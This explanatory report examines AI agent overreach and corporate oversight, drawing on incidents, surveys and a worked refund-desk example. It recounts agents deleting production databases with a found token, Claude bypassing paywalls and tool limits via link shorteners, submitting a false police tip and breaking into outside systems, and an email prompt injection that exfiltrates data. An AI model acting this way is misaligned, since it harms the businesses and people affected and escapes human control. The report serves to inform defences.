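Crane says that the agent had explicit safety rules. The one he quotes forbade destructive "git commands" (commands to the program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. It doesn't mention databases. A human engineer would see that deleting the customers' data was worse than anything the rules listed, but a limit is weak if it relies on the reader to extend it sensibly. Crane concludes more broadly that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

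Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system still billed them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He does not say how much money was lost.

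Railway recovered the data, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. The popular story that the agent destroyed the database and all its backups is therefore only partly right. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. On this account, the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

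Crane says that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could create narrower ones, for a single workspace or project, but concedes that Railway's process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. Both could be largely right, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a program can act but not what it can do there. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production database, but one restricted to production, where PocketOS presumably needed to manage its domains, might still have allowed the deletion.

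Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, a 48-hour window for undoing volume deletions, but it covered only deletions made through the website, not those a program made through the API. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the window now covered the API too.

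Neither account is neutral, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was defending his employer. But they agree on the most important events: an agent found a powerful token and used it for a purpose nobody had approved, and no check came between the request and the deletion.

### Four routes to overreach

Agents sometimes exceed their authority because an instruction is ambiguous. If an employee tells the refund agent to "make this right", the agent has to guess whether that means an apology, a refund or a refund plus a voucher. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo describes asking an agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database along with its disk and set up an empty replacement. People often use words like "analyse" when they want a fix, even though "analyse" does not mean "repair". The post is a few lines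 from one customer, so it only illustrates the problem.

Better evidence comes from *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies.

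The form cases show that a loose instruction can lead an agent to take unintended actions. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and it submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). An instruction to perform tasks on whatever page comes up is broad enough to include submitting forms to the police.

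Agents can also exceed their authority when something blocks a task and they look for a way around it. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential mismatch, and in Anthropic's cases Claude ran into a fee, a missing token or a limit in its own tool. Error messages often don't show whether a system is broken or an action is forbidden, and the two call for different responses. At the refund desk, the payment tool might reject a 150-dollar refund because it is over the limit, and the agent might then issue a 150-dollar gift card instead. This would satisfy the customer and close the complaint, so a retailer that measures only closed complaints would count it as a success.

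An agent can also act on a false belief about its situation. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This may not be the true cause, for the same reason that the Replit apology is unreliable, but the mistake is plausible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) documents the problem more carefully. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

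Correcting an agent's false belief that it is in a simulation may not be enough to stop it from taking offensive actions. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took such actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

The remaining route is prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in a customer's receipt. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a person's email using a tool that can also send messages. A malicious email causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A tool that can only read email, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the person must press "send" would prevent this.

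Agents often exceed their authority without an attacker's involvement, and Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without one. Cyera sells data security, and its collection cannot show what share of overreach comes from manipulation. Still, a company that looks only for hostile text will miss cases like Replit and PocketOS.

The retailer can address each route separately by writing clearer instructions, telling the agent to stop and report when something blocks it, labelling test systems plainly, and filtering incoming text. But all of these depend on the model responding as intended. A payment tool that cannot exceed 100 dollars enforces that limit whether the agent misunderstood the request, improvised, mistook the live shop for a test or followed a stranger's instructions. OWASP therefore advises companies to have the receiving system check each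 request against policy rather than leave the decision to the model.

### How Anthropic's setting differs from an ordinary company's

Some of Anthropic's tests were unusually likely to produce trouble. In some, agents were sent to random webpages and told to find something to do there, which a retailer would not do. The four break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, which ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct an attack.

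That is reasonable for the break-ins, but less reassuring for the workarounds in the October report, because any company's agent will eventually encounter a paywall or a blocked tool request. The report also covers Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which is probably closer to ordinary office work than the tests are.

Anthropic also searches for misbehaviour much more thoroughly than most companies could. After finding the fourth break-in, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases of similar or greater severity. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate of break-ins, because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

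An ordinary company may be more exposed in one respect, because its agents often work close to customer records and payment systems, as the one at PocketOS did. An agent in a test, by contrast, may have nothing valuable within reach. Anthropic's reports are therefore useful evidence of what kinds of overreach occur, but not of how often a retailer should expect them.

Anthropic says the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. The Philadelphia police took the false tip more seriously and said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

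### What 202 technology leaders reported

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, asked 202 technology and security leaders directly about agent overreach in a survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and AI agents. The respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the results.

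Of these, 65% said that an agent had acted outside "its intended scope or authorized access", in TechInformed's wording. That category is somewhat broader than agent overreach. For example, an agent meant to discuss only refunds goes outside its intended scope if it answers a question about store opening hours, but it may not have broken any rule.

The 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported measurable impact on the organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss that somebody caught before it did material harm. Near misses therefore make up more than half of the total. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* presents the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would mean that only 19% of organisations had suffered any impact. According to TechInformed's breakdown, the correct figure is 29% of all respondents.

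Even if the sample were random, the 65% would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points. In April, a separate study, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), had put the share at 53%. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned that study, so the concern about sponsors remains.

Cequence gave most prominence to a different result. Its press release says that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 33% applied least privilege, the practice of giving a system only the permissions its task requires. Mascellino's milder wording, "at least somewhat confident", could cover many people with serious doubts.

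Even if everyone who applied least privilege was also confident, at least 61% of respondents still had some confidence in their agents' limits without applying it. A permission that nobody has reviewed may happen to be narrow, but Cequence says that the two-thirds who didn't apply least privilege used broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Their confidence seems poorly founded, particularly where nobody reviews the permissions at all.

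Cequence gains when companies decide they need better controls, and one of EMA's recommendations was to check an agent's authorisation while it runs, which is close to what Cequence sells. This may explain why the confidence gap made the headline, though it is no reason to think that EMA misreported the answers. The headline figures also don't show whether companies that applied least privilege had fewer incidents. EMA could test this by comparing them with companies that didn't apply it.

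### Least privilege in practice

Least privilege for the refund agent starts with its own login, separate from any employee's. The login can read orders but not change them, and it can pay refunds only to the original card and up to the agreed limit. The retailer also removes the general email tool. OWASP recommends the same approach for broad tools, such as one that runs any command on a computer. If the agent only needs to write a file, the company should give it a tool that only writes files.

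Permissions also need an end date. Suppose the retailer raises the refund limit to 300 dollars for the January returns rush. With a standing permission, the higher limit may still apply in June. The higher limit would end with the rush if the payment system checked before each refund whether it was still in force. Only 34.2% of EMA's respondents checked authorisation when the agent acted.

Abandoned pilot projects are another risk. In the EMA survey, about 30% of pilot projects with agents had stopped indefinitely or for good, and companies had not cleaned up many of them, even though the agents had credentials and access to live systems. A leftover token can lead to harm if another agent finds it, as the PocketOS case shows.

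### Which practices raise the risk most

There is little measured evidence of how much particular practices change the chance of overreach. Surveys show how common some practices are, and incidents show what they made possible, but neither measures that effect. The simulated airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, in which rule checks blocked some of the agents' requests, come closest. Most of the remaining evidence is expert advice.

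The table ranks five practices by the strength of the case against them, with incidents and tests counting for more than advice.

| Practice | Incidents and measurements | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write access to live systems | Replit; PocketOS; reportedly a Swedish television production | OWASP: read-only access where the task allows it |
| 2. No limits on deletion or spending | Replit; PocketOS; rule checks blocked requests in simulated tests | OWASP: human approval for high-impact actions, and caps on how many actions an agent can take in a given time |
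| 3. Shared or reused credentials | PocketOS; 3% of Mascellino's survey respondents said agents shared or inherited credentials | OWASP: no general-purpose accounts with high privileges |
| 4. Inherited user rights | PocketOS, probably | OWASP: act for one specific user, with the minimum access |
| 5. Backups within reach | PocketOS, though Railway recovered the data | Crane: keep backups apart from the data they protect |

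Write access ranks first because none of the deletions could have happened without it. The television case is the newest and the least certain. Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the production server.

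Limits on individual changes, such as deletions and spending, are the second defence for the many agents that must change live systems to be useful. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze on changes, and Railway's API had neither a confirmation step nor an undo.

Shared credentials may deserve to rank higher than third. The 3% in EMA's survey is low, but another 32.2% of respondents said that their organisations required a unique identity for every agent but did not consistently enforce the rule. Such a company may not know which agents share a login. Reusing a token for a new purpose is also easy to overlook, because the token still works.

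An agent that runs on an engineer's computer and can open every file the engineer can has inherited that engineer's rights. This is easy to confuse with sharing a credential, as when an agent uses a supervisor's password. The PocketOS agent probably found the token through inherited rights, since Abdelwahab says the token was stored on the user's machine. Acting with one user's rights is still safer than using a general account that can read everybody's files, so inheriting rights is a risk mainly when the user has far more access than the task needs.

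Backups come last here only because they limit the damage from overreach without making it less likely. PocketOS went a weekend without three months of bookings, when better backups would have limited the disruption to an afternoon. A company that already lets an agent write to its live database should probably fix its backups first, since a separate copy helps no matter which of the other practices the company has neglected.

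The incidents that reach the news may distort this order. A deleted database is dramatic and its owner notices at once, but an agent that uses inherited rights to read a colleague's salary file may go unnoticed. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for phone app developers, recommends minimal permissions, narrow tools and human approval for every high-impact operation, but does not rank these dangers.

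### What tighter limits cost

The cost of a limit depends on how much ordinary work it interrupts. Suppose 100 of the retailer's refunds each month exceed a 100-dollar limit, and an employee spends five minutes reviewing each one, at a cost of 3 dollars. The reviews cost 300 dollars a month. Preventing one mistaken payment of 5,000 dollars would cover nearly 17 months of reviews, so the limit is worth having even if it rarely stops one.

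A limit of 20 dollars is harder to justify. If it added 900 reviews a month, it would cost another 2,700 dollars, and each extra review could save at most 100 dollars. To break even, employees would have to stop at least 27 completely mistaken refunds, or 3% of the extra cases. Customers owed 25 dollars would also wait longer for their money, and the retailer might reasonably question whether the agent was worth buying.

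Companies report that security concerns hold back their agent projects, though the figures are rough. 24x7 reports that 98% of cybersecurity respondents in a survey by Apono, which sells access-management software, said security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope. One extra review step was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure how large the effects were. In EMA's survey, security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of stalled pilots, though it may have been right to stop some of them.

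Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents in its October report. Claude can no longer submit a false tip to a police site from one of those tests, but Anthropic also lost a direct way to test how it behaves on real websites, where customers use it.

Some limits have few drawbacks. Railway's 48-hour delay lets an agent finish its work and gives the owner time to reverse it. The main drawbacks are the extra storage and the wait when a company needs to erase something quickly. Replit's planning mode is at the other extreme. It prevents damage by stopping the agent from changing anything, so somebody else has to do the work.

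Separating test systems from live ones is often a good compromise, because the agent can experiment freely on a copy and an employee moves the finished work across. This works only if the agent cannot reach a credential for the live system from the test system. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the production database.

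## How oversight weakens and what it then lets through

The request that deleted PocketOS's database needed no approval, took nine seconds and left the company with a usable backup that was three months old. A person asked to approve the request would probably have refused, but nobody could have pressed a stop button in time. Oversight consists of several separate tasks, and a company can do one well while neglecting another that it turns out to need. In surveys from 2026, most organisations say they can stop an agent, but far fewer can detect in time that they should. Many also rely on human approval, which covers very little of the work once a system is busy.

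### Six tasks at the refund desk

The retailer first has to know which AI systems it is running. It needs a list of each system's owner, purpose and credentials, and somebody to keep it up to date. The list becomes inaccurate when a department buys its own tool, or when a pilot ends and nobody removes the agent's login, as happened at many companies in EMA's survey. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at large US technology companies in January and February, who reported that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. The figure is rough because leaders have to guess at projects nobody told them about. The missing entries still matter, because 45% of the leaders also reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data caused by employees using unauthorised AI tools.

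The second task is approving actions. The approver has to see the action before it happens, have the evidence to judge it and be free to refuse. Approval can also go out of date. The retailer might approve its agent in March, when the agent can only read orders, and never review that approval after a developer connects the payment tool in June.

Many companies are dropping approvals deliberately. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Respondents could say yes if this applied to only a few actions, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% of organisations have abandoned sign-off. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring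 software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. Both results could be right, since the 70% is the share of organisations that have dropped some approvals and the 69% is the estimated share of decisions that people still check.

To watch an agent, the retailer needs a complete record of its actions and a person or program that notices when something looks wrong. In Zorz's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. With only partial visibility, the retailer might see on a dashboard that the agent closed 400 complaints yesterday, but not that it paid 60 of them without opening the order.

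To stop an agent, an organisation needs a way to cut off its access and someone on duty with the authority to use it. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes Sultan Meghji, a technology consultant and former official at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that an agent may take a bad action "and then take a thousand more in ...". At that speed, the refund agent could pay out 100,000 dollars in 100-dollar refunds before an employee found the control to stop it.

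The employee may also need permission. In EY's poll of technology companies, 50% said their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt an important project on their own authority if it failed safety or ethical rules. Another 42% said the board or chief executive would have to intervene or approve. Waiting for that approval may be reasonable when cancelling a project, but it is much too slow when an agent is overpaying customers on a Sunday night.

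Reversing a mistake requires a recent backup or an undo function, and staff who know that it works. Jason Lemkin didn't know he could restore his Replit database until he tried. Some actions can't be undone. The retailer can restore a deleted stock record or ask a customer to return an overpayment, but it can't recall an email that gave a stranger somebody's home address.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the failure by explaining it, compensating whoever it hurt and preventing a repeat. The Air Canada ruling made the company answerable to its customer but did not decide who inside a company is responsible. At the refund desk, the head of customer service wrote the 100-dollar limit, a developer connected a credential that allowed more, and an employee may have clicked "approve", so each can blame the others. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports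 a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Among questions about how companies were losing track of AI, 37% said it had caused confusion over who owns a decision.

Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, and the head of security should own the controls, including how quickly somebody can stop the agent. This division is sensible because the business leader, such as the head of customer service, decides how much work to hand over and benefits when it goes well. Nandakumara says security otherwise becomes the owner by default, although it did not make the business decision.

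### Fourteen seconds per refund

Suppose the retailer's system drafts 2,000 replies and refunds a day, and one employee must approve them all. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, she has 14.4 seconds for each, but opening the order, finding the right policy and comparing them with the draft takes about two minutes. So she reads the draft, sees nothing odd and approves it, and the retailer's records will show that a person approved every refund.

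More time would help only if she used it to check information outside the draft. A language model writes a wrong refund decision as smoothly as a right one, with the customer's name, the order number and a plausible reason. She can't tell from "you are within the 60-day returns period" that the boots were a sale item with a 30-day limit. An employee who reads only the text is checking its grammar and tone, which the model handles best. The invented references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government also looked plausible.

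Oversight also weakens through habit. If 98% of drafts are right, an employee who approves everything without reading is right 98% of the time and finishes early. She rarely learns about the other 2%, because customers who receive too much money seldom complain. A more accurate model can make her less attentive still. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, she sees one wrong draft in every 500 instead of one in every 50, so each careful check is less likely to find an error. If her manager also counts approvals per hour, she loses time when she refuses a draft and usually faces no consequences for approving a bad one.

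In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of managers believed their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. They were judging other people's behaviour, so the true figure may be higher or lower. None of these surveys tested reviewers on outputs known to be wrong, so they can't show how many errors a reviewer catches or how soon reviewers start approving output out of habit.

### Three errors out of forty

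A company can still work out how much a reviewer could achieve. Suppose 2% of the retailer's 2,000 daily outputs are wrong. A reviewer reads a random 10% of them and catches 70% of the errors she sees:

2,000 × 0.02 = 40 wrong outputs

40 × 0.10 = 4 wrong outputs in her sample

4 × 0.70 = 2.8 errors found

She finds about 3 of the 40, and the rest reach customers. The table shows what happens if the retailer reviews more outputs, at two minutes each.

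| Share reviewed | Outputs read per day | Time needed | Errors found if she catches 70% | Errors found if she catches 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 400 | 13 hours 20 minutes | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 14 | 7 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 66 hours 40 minutes | 28 | 14 |

It would take ten people to review every output, and they would still miss 12 errors a day. Telling one reviewer to work twice as fast might not help. She would read 400 outputs in the same shift, but if her catch rate halved to 35%, she would still find 2.8 errors.

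The 70% is assumed, but the retailer could measure it. Over a month, a manager could add 50 drafts with known errors to the review queue and make sure none can reach a customer. If the reviewer flags 35, her catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since a misspelt name is much easier to spot than a wrong deadline.

A random sample stops few errors but measures the error rate well. In 20 working days the reviewer reads 4,000 outputs and finds about 56 errors. Dividing by her 70% catch rate gives 80 errors, or 2% of the outputs. If the error rate doubled after a software update, her findings would roughly double, and the manager could investigate. But if the agent made a single mistaken $5,000 refund that month, she would have only a 7% chance of catching it. The retailer can therefore use sampling to monitor the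 system but shouldn't count it as approval.

### How EY arrived at 6%

The best recent evidence on whether companies combine these tasks is *Trust in Agentic AI*, a survey that EY (2026) released on 3 December. According to GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026), EY and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 people in July and August, including 1,606 top executives and 148 senior government officials. They came from 25 countries, had some responsibility for AI and worked at organisations that already used agents. Each organisation had annual revenue or a budget of at least 250 million dollars, or at least 1 billion in large markets such as the United States and Japan.

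EY's headline finding was that 6% of organisations could monitor their agents, detect failures and recover from them. To be counted, an organisation had to meet three conditions for most or all of its agents. First, it had to monitor them constantly and be able to export a log of what each one did, which left 26% of organisations. It also had to be able to detect an out-of-control agent before it did financial or operational harm, which left 11%. Finally, it needed a set procedure for stopping and undoing a wrong action, which left 105 organisations, or 6%.

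Most organisations failed at the first step. Of the roughly 193 that passed the first two, more than half also passed the third. The 6% is a fair estimate of how many organisations have the whole set, but it doesn't mean that only 6% can undo a mistake. A company with excellent backups but patchy logs would fall outside the 6%, even though it could reverse a lot of damage.

A more worrying weakness is that many companies can stop an agent but can't tell in time that they need to. About 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, but 44% could stop one without being able to detect the problem before it did harm.

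Even the 65% may be too high. Only 46% of chief executives said their organisations could stop an agent at once, compared with 67% of other top executives. International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) highlights the chief executives' answer. Chief executives may know less about the controls, or their colleagues may be overconfident. Either way, a chief executive who has to authorise a shutdown ought to know whether one is possible.

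Human review had similar gaps. In the EY survey, 62% of respondents said that staff able to spot problems and intervene reviewed most or all of their agents, but only 23% applied such review consistently to every agent. An organisation that reviews most of its agents could still miss one that makes payments.

About one in five leaders told Deloitte that their organisations had mature governance for agents. That share is higher than EY's figure, but it measures something else. Deloitte says such governance needs, for example, clear limits on agents' decisions, real-time monitoring and audit trails. EY calculated its figure from answers about particular capabilities, which leaves less room for respondents to overrate their organisations. Neither firm inspected any organisation's systems, and both sell advice on governance.

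### What got through

In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported an agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or correction. EY didn't measure severity, so this could include an agent that an employee had to restart. More usefully, a third of respondents said an agent had reached, or tried to reach, data, tools or systems beyond its intended scope, although that includes attempts the organisation blocked.

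Among the 1,204 respondents who reported that an agent had taken a wrong action, 37% said at least one such action had taken effect and needed correcting. That is about 445 organisations, or a quarter of the whole sample.

Organisations with all three of EY's capabilities reported problems about as often as the others, but were better at containing them. Among organisations that reported wrong actions, 77% of those with all three capabilities had blocked every one before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. This fits the idea that oversight limits the damage from failures without preventing them. However, the similar reporting rates could hide a real difference in the number of failures, because an organisation that watches its agents closely will notice problems that others miss.

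The 77% comes from at most 105 organisations, so it would have a margin of error of at least eight percentage points even in a random sample. EY also warns that its comparisons show correlation and that successful organisations may simply invest more in controls. The same caution applies to the finding in the title of EY's press release, which links the controls to greater savings. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations with the full set of controls named savings of time or cost on individual tasks as a leading benefit, against 39% of the others. Those with the full set also gave their agents more to do, which alone could produce the savings.

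Telecommunications companies most often had the full set of capabilities (17 of 92), followed by banks and capital markets firms (15 of 137). None of the 93 healthcare organisations had it. EY points out that the two leading industries both run operations centres around the clock and face rules on recovering from outages. Telecoms companies probably built many of these capabilities to deal with network failures and then extended them to agents, whereas a hospital or a retailer may have to start from nothing.

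### From 75% to 56% in a month

Monthly surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat, reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), appear to show companies returning to human approval. VentureBeat asked whether organisations let agents make certain changes to live software or systems without human review once the changes had passed automated tests. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that they already did or were building towards it within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

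The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is about 66 people out of 118. The July and August samples were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so neither was random. If both had been random, and if July's group was the same size, the fall of 19 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

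Plumb notes that people with the final say on buying AI made up 53% of respondents in August, up from 44% in July. This can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than average to drop human review in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among the buyers alone, the share willing to drop it fell from 88% to 61%.

The groups probably differed in other ways. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and large companies rarely adopt software that fast. A month earlier, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of organisations that fully trusted automated evaluation had nearly tripled. Such large swings suggest that the results reflect changes in who responded more than changes at the companies.

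An earlier round makes a steady decline look even less likely. In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), two-thirds of the 157 enterprises surveyed already allowed changes on automated evaluation alone or were working towards it. If that share also excluded organisations without agents, the figure rose from about 67% to 75% and then fell to 56%. If it included everyone, the comparable figure for August is 47%. The three readings rise and then fall, and they come from different groups, so they do not show a trend.

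The 56% also combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed such changes for certain low-risk cases, and another 24% were working towards allowing them. If a company postponed its plans, the total would fall even though no agent had been restricted.

Companies may still have had good reason to become more cautious. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that, within the past year, an agent or another language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. Plumb rules out one popular explanation, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower AI development, because it appeared on 12 September. VentureBeat could find out whether companies changed course by surveying the same ones again.

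If they did, their reviewers may soon have more work. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review, almost the same as July's 31%. These answers give no sign that companies are hiring enough reviewers to handle the approvals they say they will keep, though the question doesn't measure budgets.

### The case for fewer approvals

Approvals slow work down, and the people who run AI projects resent it. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% said AI initiatives needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. Of those, 91% also wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. Separately, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, but that figure mostly reflects the smaller companies in the sample. It was 90% at companies with revenue of up to 5 billion dollars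 and 70% at larger ones.

The two wishes are compatible if most of the current approvals achieve little. Suppose each wrong output costs the retailer 30 dollars and a reviewer's time costs 60 cents a minute. Reading a random 200 outputs costs 240 dollars and prevents 84 dollars of losses. The retailer would save money by cancelling the review, but it would lose the information the sample provides about the error rate.

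Now suppose a program compares every output with the order system and the current policy, and flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer then reads the 130 flagged outputs, of which 32 are wrong, and finds about 22 of the errors. This takes 4 hours 20 minutes, costs 156 dollars and prevents 672 dollars of losses. The program's accuracy doesn't drop after lunch, and the reviewer spends her time where errors are fairly common, which should also make her less likely to approve outputs by habit.

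The retailer could let small refunds through without review, correct any mistakes later, and use the time saved to check actions it can't undo, such as sending personal data or closing an account. This might let slightly more small errors through, but it would be worthwhile if the reviewer stopped one serious error that she would otherwise have approved in 14 seconds.

The main weakness of this argument is that an automated check finds only the kinds of error somebody thought to test for. In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents reported failures that had passed internal tests. In the earlier round, only one organisation in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint was that results didn't match what happened in real use. A human reviewer with time to look can notice that a technically valid refund makes no sense. Automated checks are therefore safest as a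 replacement for reviewers in routine cases governed by a rule that a program can check, such as that a refund must not exceed the price paid.

Correcting mistakes later also works only if the company can find and reverse them. Many organisations seem to have removed approvals before they could do either. In EY's survey, 41% let agents make or approve important business decisions, while 6% had the full set of capabilities for catching and undoing a wrong one. In Zorz's, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Nandakumara says that companies put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

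Organisations with better controls are more willing to give their agents freedom. EconoTimes reports that 54% of those with EY's full set of controls were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. This is consistent with the idea that a company can safely replace prior approval with monitoring and recovery, though confident companies may simply be more likely both to adopt controls and to give agents freedom.

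Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) describes a survey by the firm in which 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. For the refund desk, the order of the changes matters more than the final number of approvals. The retailer should first make the payment tool enforce the limit, log every payment and hold each one for an hour so that somebody can cancel it. It can then stop asking an employee to approve 20-dollar refunds. If it drops the approvals first, it will discover its mistakes when the accounts close at the end of the month.

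## How often each failure happens and how to compare them

The retailer can do only so much checking, so it needs to know whether its assistant's false answers or its agent's unauthorised payments cost it more. Surveys don't settle this, and their estimates of how common AI incidents are vary widely. In McKinsey's trust survey, about 8% of organisations reported an incident. In a study that Economist Enterprise ran with support from the data security company Rubrik, 98% had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent, according to AAP. The figures differ mostly because the surveys counted different things and asked different people.

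### What counts as an incident

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classifies an event as an incident if an AI system did harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) applies this rule to a news story about companies adopting agents faster than they can govern them. The story reported no harm, so the OECD filed it as a hazard. Counting every entry in the monitor as an incident would therefore include press coverage of a vendor's research.

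AvePoint, which sells software for managing and protecting company data, counted a much wider range of incidents. *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 88.4% of organisations had at least one "security breach" due to AI agents in the past 12 months. Leaked data was the most common kind (50.1%), followed by malicious or untrusted input that manipulated an agent (49.6%). The total also includes agents that acted without the required approval and logs too poor to support an investigation, so it combines overreach and weak oversight with ordinary security failures.

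AvePoint's figure for generative AI, 89.5%, covers an even wider range of events. According to SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight*, these included inaccurate content and the discovery of an AI assistant the company had not approved. Under this definition, the retailer's chatbot error about the returns deadline would count as a security breach.

Counting near misses can change a result just as much. In FusionAuth's survey, 65% of respondents had a confirmed security incident involving AI and identity in the past year and another 23% had a near miss, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*. EMA's survey for Cequence also had a headline figure of 65%, but it included near misses. Excluding near misses from both surveys gives 65% for FusionAuth and 29% for EMA, while including them gives 88% and 65%.

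Survey results vary less for serious events than for incidents in general. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 65% of whom had an incident involving an agent in the past year. The survey found financial losses for 35%, presumably of those with an incident, or about 23% of the whole sample. Kroll (2026), a risk consultancy, found that 76% of organisations had a security incident involving AI within two years and 27% reported costs above $1 million. Springer Professional describes a study in which 95% of executives had experienced negative consequences from AI and 39% reported severe or extremely severe incidents.

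| Survey | Any event | More serious events |
|---|---|---|
| EY, December 2026 | 99% had a problem or near miss | About 25% had a wrong action take effect |
| Springer Professional | 95% had a negative consequence | 39% had a severe incident |
| Kroll | 76% had an incident in two years | 27% had costs above 1 million dollars |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 65% had an incident | About 23% lost money |
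| EMA | 65% had an incident or near miss | 29% had a measurable impact |

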